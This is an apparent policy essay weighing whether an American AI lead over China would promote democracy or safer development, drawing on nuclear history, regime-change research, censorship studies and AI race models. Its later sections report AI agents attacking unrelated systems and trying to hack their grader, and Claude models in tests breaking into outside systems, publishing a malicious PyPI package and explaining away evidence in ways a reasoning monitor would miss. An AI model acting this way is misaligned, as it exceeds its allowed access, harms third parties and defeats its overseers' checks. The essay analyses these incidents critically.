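From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It wanted free elections in Eastern Europe, which Stalin had promised at the Yalta conference. Instead, communists rigged Poland's election in January 1947 and seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade the following May, after an airlift had kept the city supplied. Repression inside the Soviet Union got worse during these four years.

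Truman later claimed that an ultimatum from him had driven Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946, but historians have found no record of it. The US nuclear monopoly may have been more useful for defence. The bomb was possibly one reason Soviet forces didn't shoot down planes during the Berlin airlift, though Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war.

Advocates can fairly answer that the nuclear monopoly gave America only weak superiority. America had nine warheads in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The superintelligence that Aschenbrenner expects would be a far greater advantage. But the monopoly lasted at least twice as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for, and Stalin used the time to build his own bomb.

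### Do stronger states get their way?

In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when states demanded a change and threatened force if they didn't get it. They counted a demand as successful only if the target met it in full and the challenger didn't have to fight. By that standard, nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 percent of the time. After allowing for other factors, such as the stakes and the balance of conventional forces, they found no statistically clear difference between nuclear states and the rest.

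In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), however, Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. He argues that this side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a higher risk of one.

The disagreement is partly about what to count, because a crisis can have a winner even if nobody has demanded anything. In 1964, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database Kroenig used records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) objected to Sechser's data because some of the statistical models imply that weaker states make more successful threats, which he considers absurd. That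 result may be less absurd than it sounds, since a weak state has good reason to avoid a confrontation unless it expects to win.

In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser argue that both sides include too many cases in which nuclear weapons played no part. They find that states have backed only ten demands with nuclear threats since 1945, and that about 30 percent of those demands worked. The plausible successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet threat to China in 1969.

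Advocates of an AI lead could use this study more than they have. Downes and Glaser argue that governments that expect a nuclear threat take it into account before entering a crisis, so those that enter anyway are usually determined enough to resist. Superiority helps more when it comes as a shock, as it did to Japan. AI might cause a similar shock, for instance through a weapon that Chinese planners didn't know was possible.

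But Japan had no nuclear weapons and was already losing the war. It became a democracy after it surrendered, during an occupation of nearly seven years, under a constitution that American officials drafted. None of the advocates discussed here proposes to occupy China.

Advocates could also draw on Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation of why nuclear threats fail. Nuclear weapons can't capture a town intact or free a hostage, and a state that used them would face a severe diplomatic backlash, so the target often doesn't believe the threat. AI-guided drones would be more precise and easier to use, which could make threats more believable. However, several threats failed even though the United States had ample conventional forces to carry them out. In 1989 it demanded the removal of Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, and had to invade to remove him. It can't safely invade a country with a nuclear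 arsenal.

The demand would also be unusually hard to meet. A government that agrees to allow free speech has to keep allowing it while its opponents use it to organise against the government, whereas it only has to withdraw from a disputed outpost once.

Superiority may still be useful for defence. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons may well help to deter attacks, even though they don't help states force concessions through threats.

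### When outsiders remove the government

If threats fail, a much stronger state can try to overthrow the government. Downes and Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied 70 twentieth-century cases in which one state forced out another's leaders. They report in International Security's summary of their work, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, that the targets became little more democratic, on average, than similar states that outsiders had left alone. Democracies that intervened were no better at making their targets democratic than dictatorships were.

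Removing a leader while leaving the rest of the system in place worked worst. Sponsoring elections and building new institutions could help, but only in countries that were already fairly rich and socially homogeneous, or had been democracies before. West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic division when the Americans arrived.

Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, thinks different cases might give a more hopeful result. The study leaves out foreign interventions to settle civil wars, some of which ended in stable democracy, and countries such as El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally towards elections without deposing its leader. But it also leaves out failed attempts to remove a leader, and adding those could make the record look worse.

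China meets some of the conditions better than Iraq or Afghanistan did. It is an industrial country, and more than 90 percent of its people belong to one ethnic group, the Han. If the Communist Party fell, democracy might have a better chance there than the average case suggests. But the governments that outsiders topple are mostly those of weak, poor states, and China's strength makes an attempt there almost impossible.

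The United States has tried to change authoritarian governments twice this year, both times with easier targets. In January its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026) suggested that the operation might turn out to be more a removal of the regime's leader than a change of regime. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Sullivan's *Trump said 'we must abandon the failed policy of nation building'* (2026) reported that President Trump told Iranians to "seize control of your destiny" about an hour after the first missiles struck.

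The two attacking countries found and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, but they had no government ready to replace his, and his son succeeded him. In May, Semafor's *Iran tightens domestic crackdown* (2026) reported that executions had reached their highest level in 30 years. By July, the regime had weathered the attacks and its hardliners had grown stronger, according to *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026).

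In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) examined two centuries of cases and found that regime change by a foreign power makes civil war more likely and doesn't reduce the chance of conflict between the target and the state that intervened. Amodei proposes to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from inside, but he doesn't explain how intelligence services could weaken the Chinese government without risking civil war. China has some 600 nuclear warheads, so a civil war there would also endanger a great many people in other countries.

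### What Atoms for Peace achieved

Amodei's model for the inducements is Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's plan for the nuclear powers to give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The shared stockpile stayed small. Most of the help came through agreements between the United States and individual countries, which promised peaceful use and accepted inspections in return for research reactors, fuel and training.

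Washington didn't ask the recipients to become democracies. They included Spain under Franco, Iran under the shah, South Africa under apartheid, and Pakistan. Spain and South Africa did become democracies decades later, but it would be hard to attribute that to their reactors. The programme's political achievement was helping to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons.

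It also spread nuclear knowledge. Like India, South Africa put peaceful help to military use, training scientists under the programme and later building six bombs. In a 2009 article on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them. Nicholas Miller disputed the link in 2017, arguing that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons because they also make a country more exposed to sanctions and detection. Even if Miller is right, AI would be harder to police than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. A model that designs medicines may also help to design weapons, and its owner can copy it.

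The Soviet Union joined the international agency and also ran its own programme of nuclear assistance. China was among the recipients, and it tested a bomb in 1964. Today Chinese developers give away models that are only months behind the best American ones. A government that dislikes the democratic coalition's political terms could use those models instead, and would lose little unless the American lead grew a great deal. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a sympathetic account, accepts that the plan depends on democracies having a monopoly over the most powerful AI.

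The European Union is a more encouraging precedent. Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries in and around Europe between 1988 and 2004. They found that a credible offer of membership was associated with democratic reform, while smaller rewards had much less effect. But many of the governments that accepted the offer wanted to be democratic anyway, and their voters wanted to join. Belarus's dictator, Alexander Lukashenko, kept his country out. Hungary joined in 2004, and its government began weakening the courts and press in 2010, when the EU could no longer withhold membership.

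### Would the Communist Party take the deal?

A ruling party has to weigh what it would gain against the chance that it would lose power. Suppose its leaders think they have a chance *s* of staying in power if they refuse the bargain and *d* if they accept it. Holding power is worth V to them, and AI's benefits would add B as long as they keep it. They accept if

d × (V + B) > s × V.

If accepting lowers their chance from 90 percent to 60 percent, B has to be more than half of V. If it lowers their chance to 30 percent, B has to be more than twice V. Cures for cancer and very fast growth might be worth that much to ordinary citizens, but citizens wouldn't make the decision.

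The bargain could also help the leaders stay in power. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, grew much richer and remained a one-party state. Growth probably made the Communist Party more popular. If AI's benefits had the same effect, the Party would readily accept them for that reason, and the plan would fail to change Chinese politics.

Amodei's wish to share AI's medical benefits with everyone also weakens the offer. If Chinese patients will get the new medicines whatever their government does, the coalition can't use those medicines to bargain with that government.

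A deal would be easier if the Party believed the other side would let it survive. American policy towards Saddam Hussein shows what can go wrong. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected lifting sanctions even if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations, and indicated that only a change of government might bring a change of policy. Jackson cites analysts who think this gave Saddam no reason to cooperate. Saddam told his advisers that he could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

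Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in a 2003 deal and worked with the United States against terrorism. Eight years later, NATO helped rebels to overthrow him. His agreements with the United States were about weapons, not democracy, and they worked for a while because Washington seemed willing to leave him in power. A Chinese leader who studied the case might conclude that an agreement on AI safety was possible, but would want a stronger guarantee of staying in power than Gaddafi had.

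### Who reads the uncensored news?

Free information doesn't require the rulers' consent. But uncensored AI can lead to the reform movement hoped for in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* only if people want the information and can get it.

From 2015, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them a free tool for getting past the censors. Nearly half of the students who received it never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. In 2019 Chen and Yang concluded that free access alone made no difference to what students knew about politically sensitive subjects.

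They also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, using quizzes whose answers were in articles on the New York Times's Chinese-language site. Those students kept reading foreign news after the quizzes ended. They became better informed, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about China's economy. They also passed a little of what they had learned on to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many more people got free access, because too few would look for the news or spread it.

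These were students at elite universities in a quiet period, and people may become more curious when something goes wrong. Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues found in 2022 that more people in China evaded the censors during the first COVID lockdowns, and that some of them also read about sensitive subjects unrelated to the virus. Free access might therefore have little effect for years and then a large effect in a crisis.

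AI could also reduce the problem of low demand. Chen and Yang's students had to choose to visit a news site, whereas a student who uses a chatbot for homework might ask it a political question in passing and get an honest answer. Chatbots can be persuasive, too. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief in the theories fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But those Americans had no reason to fear the police, and changing someone's mind is much easier than getting them to join a protest.

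Whoever controls the chatbot can use the same power. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere, and found that the Chinese models refused to answer more often and gave more inaccurate answers. Chinese law requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to follow the state's rules on content. A student in Beijing who asks a Chinese chatbot about the massacre of 1989 is therefore more likely to get a refusal than an accurate answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have models that might inform Chinese citizens, but they don't offer them in mainland China, for security reasons that include the risk of distillation. This leaves the information plan without an obvious way to begin.

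Open-weight models could help people in authoritarian states get around censorship. Once downloaded, a small model can run on a laptop without an internet connection, so there is no traffic for a censor to block. Developers can also retrain these models to remove censorship. Jeffrey Ding mentions in ChinAI that Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1. A dissident could therefore use a Chinese model to get answers that its maker would have suppressed.

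Even so, protesters can't use a model on a laptop to find out what happened yesterday or where to meet. They need a network for that, and a government can shut it down. Iran's authorities blocked the internet after protests and extended the blocks during this year's war, according to Semafor's *Iran's hardliners consolidate power* (2026). Satellite connections might get around such a shutdown, but they require equipment that the police can look for and confiscate.

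### Rulers who need fewer people

Srđa Popović, Amodei's example of a successful dissident, succeeded partly because most police officers did not fight to save Milošević when crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade in October 2000. In East Germany in 1989, security forces let 70,000 people march through Leipzig. In Beijing the same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, though the Party found other commanders who would. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 resistance campaigns and found in 2008 that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides.

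AI could make such refusals matter less, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting democracies to have a lead. He worries about drones, surveillance, and personal AI agents that shape a user's opinions over years. If AI can make a dictatorship permanent, democracies can't simply wait for it to collapse as the Soviet Union did.

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), in "AI-tocracy", compared Chinese police contracts for facial recognition with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest and found that local authorities were already buying more of the technology after unrest. They also used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Fine weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had a weaker effect where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition.

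The companies that won police contracts also went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers, and were more likely to export. Repression may therefore help China's AI industry, which in turn helps the state carry out repression. A rival that wants to stay ahead of China can't count on censorship and control to hold back Chinese engineers.

The study is much stronger evidence for AI surveillance than for an army of machines, because police officers still have to arrest the protesters that cameras identify. Surveillance also didn't stop people in many Chinese cities from demonstrating against COVID restrictions in November 2022. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. It had economic and medical reasons to do so, and the police later tracked down some of the demonstrators, but the episode is evidence against the idea that the state can prevent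 all dissent.

A ruler with fully automated police would still depend on the engineers who maintain the drones and run the data centres. A small group of them might be able to turn the system against him. That might make a palace coup more likely, but it would do little to help street protesters.

### Would a lead prevent AI repression?

Even if AI will make dictatorships far harder to overthrow, a two-year American lead might not prevent this, because most repression doesn't require the best models. Chinese police were using facial recognition long before today's models existed.

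Reading everyone's messages would need more computing power, though less than one might expect. If the state could collect 5,000 words a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people, it would have to read about 7 trillion words, or roughly 10 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models process. A small model with 10 billion parameters performs about 20 billion calculations per token, so reading them all would take 2 × 10²³ calculations a day, which about 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could handle. A model ten times as large would need about 60,000 chips, roughly the number that the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case might have held.

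This estimate is rough, and a system that reasoned at length about each message would need many more chips. But it suggests that export controls would make surveillance less sophisticated rather than prevent it. They might delay the most advanced version by a few years, which could matter to people who used those years to organise. A lead would do more for people outside China, since it could stop a government with such tools from conquering its neighbours. Amodei fears both a permanent dictatorship in China and a worldwide one, and superiority is a much more plausible defence against the worldwide one.

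Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, two scholars of internet governance whom Ding quotes, doubt predictions that a technology will push countries towards one form of government. They write that the internet "failed to liberate China, Russia, and Iran", and they think Chinese-style internet infrastructure is equally unlikely to make a government repressive if it hasn't already embraced authoritarianism. Results from Beraja and his colleagues partly support this view, since the police in their study bought facial recognition because they already wanted to suppress unrest.

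That argument works better against the fear that AI will turn democracies into dictatorships than against Amodei's fear that it will keep existing dictatorships in power. It also relies on the history of the internet, which left rulers dependent on soldiers and police. If drones could replace those people, that history would be a poor guide to AI's effects.

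## Does a lead make AI development safer?

A lead might give developers time to be careful, even if it had no military or political use. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he expected both to keep going as fast as they could because of AI's economic and military value. America would then have to worry about both losing to China and any unsafe systems China built.

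Opponents of AI safety laws argue that if America slows itself down, China will pull ahead, and Amodei called this "absolutely correct". He proposed export controls as a way to avoid this problem. Holding a rival back lets a country keep its lead without going faster, which would leave less time for care. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

Anthropic made the same case in its May 2026 paper and added some evidence about Chinese developers. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. But these figures concern misuse. They provide little evidence about whether a developer can control a model that acts by itself, and they don't show that close competition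 caused the difference.

A lead could give American developers time to be more cautious, but the paper is also vague about what they would do with that time. Its stated aims are "breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms, and a stronger position in safety talks with China. It includes no commitment to slow down, and in its better scenario American laboratories are still releasing much more capable models in 2028.

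Caution may also shrink the lead less than Amodei's example suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers. Chinese laboratories distil American models and reuse methods that Americans have already proved, so they have less to follow if American developers slow down. Holding finished models back for six extra months might therefore leave the gap about the same. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, America can take some precautions now, without waiting for the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

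### A race that both sides can lose

Max Tegmark thinks the size of the lead doesn't matter. In *The Hopium Wars*, he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

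His reasons are partly technical. Most work on alignment, he wrote in 2024, trains models not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them harmless goals. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model combined with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He wouldn't believe a company that claimed to have a secret one, because such a company would want its competitors to have the plan too. Even if it lost the race, it would be much better off if the winner kept control of its AI.

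Tegmark adds that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that AI smarter than people could take over, but expect to prevent it. Whether a lead helps then depends largely on how long it takes to learn to control such systems. If it takes one more year, a country with a two-year lead has time to wait, but a country with a two-month lead doesn't. If it takes 20 years, no lead that anyone has proposed is long enough.

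Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He includes AI for medical research, self-driving cars and even today's military systems. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to meet them before selling a product or, for the most dangerous systems, before building one. The standards would be numerical. Tegmark says that a jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour, and he wants companies to give a similar guarantee before they can sell AGI.

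He thinks this could begin without a treaty. China regulates drugs in its own interest, and he expects the Chinese and American governments to want control over their own AI for the same reason. Once each had its own standards, they could harmonise them and together press other countries to follow.

The proposal depends heavily on the word "control". An AI agent that works alone for a day counts as a tool if people can control it, so regulators would have to measure control, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A developer could also use a controllable tool to design a system that people can't control. And self-interest will restrain a government only if it believes the danger is real and doesn't think its own engineers can avoid it.

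Katzke and Futerman start from what advocates of racing already assume, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be about as bad as anything could be. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they think it would be more likely if the assumption is true, because only a very sudden jump in ability could give such an advantage. A faster jump would leave researchers less time to find out whether the methods that controlled the last system still work.

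They also argue that a large American lead would give China a reason to attack American laboratories before they finish. If China were close enough to expect to win, it could leave the laboratories alone, but America would then have no time to spare for safety.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The question is harder to answer for Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to be that powerful soon, than for someone who mainly wants better cyberdefences. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

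### What each side has to believe

A reader commenting on *The Hopium Wars* thought the real disagreement was whether loss of control is a worse danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he considers lasting authoritarianism much more likely if nobody acts to prevent it.

Katzke and Futerman show how a government with such beliefs could knowingly risk losing control of a superintelligence. It might see a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers any outcome of China building one as bad as losing control, it will choose to build its own.

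The example changes a good deal if the government thinks authoritarian rule would be terrible but less bad than losing control. Let L be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, p the chance that China builds it if America doesn't, and w the harm of lasting authoritarian rule, where loss of control counts as 1. The expected harm is L if America builds and

p × (L + (1 − L) × w)

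if it holds back. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from those in the first row.

| L | p | w | Harm if America builds | Harm if America holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If the risk of losing control of AI is 10 percent, whether to build it first depends on how bad authoritarian rule would be and whether China would go ahead alone. If the risk is 80 percent, which is probably closer to Tegmark's view, building first gains little or nothing whether or not China goes ahead, because whoever builds it would probably lose control. This may be why the argument from competition with China mainly persuades people who think AI can be controlled.

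Amodei would object that L isn't fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, not on a roll of the dice. On this view, a lead is valuable because it lets the leader lower L. But a lead only postpones the rival's attempt. If China carelessly builds its own superintelligence two years later, American caution will have reduced the danger from American AI but not from China's. Amodei expects carefully built AI to help defend against carelessly built AI, which is possible, but nobody has tested this with systems anywhere near that capable.

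The value of p depends on whether China could be persuaded to stop. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table gives the 2 to the country that holds back. This looks like a mistake, because holding back would then be best whatever the other country did.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Their optimism therefore depends on racing being nearly as bad for the winner as for the loser, which Aschenbrenner denies.

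They also expect that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That was plausible in 2024, but it is less plausible now that companies use the models they sell to help build the next ones.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that agreements might make AI "10% safer", and that a bigger deal would require truly convincing proof of a danger to every country. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* that he has since described several levels of agreement. Governments could ban clearly dangerous uses, test models jointly, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement or, hardest of all, slow or pause development in general. He thinks a pause is unlikely soon because it would be so hard to verify.

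Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and want America to avoid provoking it into a race. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal on the pace of AI that would keep it permanently second, even if America negotiates from strength. Some advocates of seeking a lead hope for a permanent one.

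### A model of cutting corners

The idea that close races are dangerous has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
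3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses the safety level that serves it best, given the others' choices. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know.

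| What each team knows | The winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

In the first row, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by half that amount. But it already had an even chance of winning, so it also raises its chance of causing a disaster by half that amount. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team stays safe.

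In the last row, the leader can't be as careful as it would like. Suppose its capability is 0.4 higher than its rival's and it chooses a safety level of 0.7. The rival can win by dropping its own safety just below 0.3. With enmity at 1, the rival gets nothing if the leader wins, so it accepts the added risk. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster but ensures that it wins, because the rival couldn't overtake it even by dropping every precaution.

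This supports Amodei up to a point, because a larger lead would have let the leader be more careful. But the leader has to know how far ahead it is. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 whether its rival is just behind or far behind. American developers have some idea of their lead but don't know its exact size, since estimates vary and Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models.

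When both sides' capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4 when e is 1, but 0.8 when e is 0.5. A country that doubles its lead in a way that also doubles enmity is no safer than before.

Having fewer rivals isn't always safer either. When teams know only their own capability and e is 0.5, a race between five teams is more likely to end in disaster than a race between two if µ is 1 (72 percent against 56), but less likely if µ is 5 (1.3 percent against 3). When µ is 5, only weak teams cut corners, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. In the other two information situations, extra teams never reduce the danger.

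The model leaves out a lot, including sabotage, copying and any disaster that the losing team might cause later. In it, the leader responds to the team in second place, and America's leading developers have other American companies close behind them. A national lead of two years would therefore do little for safety if Anthropic and OpenAI were still a few weeks apart. Amodei's answer is that one law can bind all American companies, but Congress hasn't passed one that slows them down.

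### What developers have done with the lead they have

The clearest case of restraint is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, which gave selected partners time to repair their software first. That delayed public access but didn't slow development.

In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

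He thought it made little sense to slow down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI goes wrong. Now he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan begins with giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, a step Anthropic took without waiting for others. Next, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

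Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold while it added new safeguards.

This restraint is real, though modest so far. It only weakly supports the idea that a big lead has to come first, because America's lead was still a matter of months and the developers became more cautious out of fear of their own models.

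President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He rejected a slowdown because America was ahead of China, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying "I want to keep it that way". Amodei would use a lead to slow down for safety, but a president who measures success by the lead itself will never want to do that, however large the lead gets.

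Companies face a similar temptation. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In November he proposed laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Between early September and early December, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by about 30 points on the index Sebastian Raschka used to measure China's lag. Some of that work may predate the September essay, so it is too early to tell whether the company has slowed down.

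### Break-ins during tests

The best public evidence of how well a leading developer controls its models comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. They ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

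Mythos 5 worried the company most. The model needed a phone number to open an email account. To buy one, it tried credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. Neither worked, so it switched to a free email service and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

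Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have stopped them, and had pursued their task recklessly.

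The setup mistake can't explain all of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the model took such actions after Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task, so these incidents were not the takeover that Tegmark fears. But its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of danger would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning would have led it to conclude that nothing was real. All four incidents happened in the kind of tests Anthropic runs before release, so delaying a model's public release would not have prevented them.

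More time did help. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. The company found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it has evidence that more alignment training reduces it. It also moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, though it resumed outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models before completing its investigation.

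Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. It happened in January and went unnoticed for at least six months, nearly as long as the lead over China ChinaTalk estimates. Anthropic has since built monitors that reliably caught and blocked such behaviour in its tests, and it didn't need a bigger lead to build them.

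## What if the leading states misuse their advantage?

Advocates of an American lead assume that the United States would use it for defence, and that voters, Congress and the courts would stop a president who used it for anything else. Anthropic, one of the strongest advocates of the lead, saw that assumption tested in 2026.

In his January essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that a government could use AI to get around the safeguards that keep a democracy's army and spies from turning on its own people, because AI needs so few operators. He says democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

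He applies the rule to four uses. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions because they can help defend a democracy, but only with extreme care and perhaps oversight from outside the executive branch. He doubts existing law is enough. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but he thinks the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating it. Until now nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out each speaker's loyalties.

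### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms let them use it for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

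Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what surveillance could do. The department held that the president and his commanders, not a supplier, decide how to fight. Its spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

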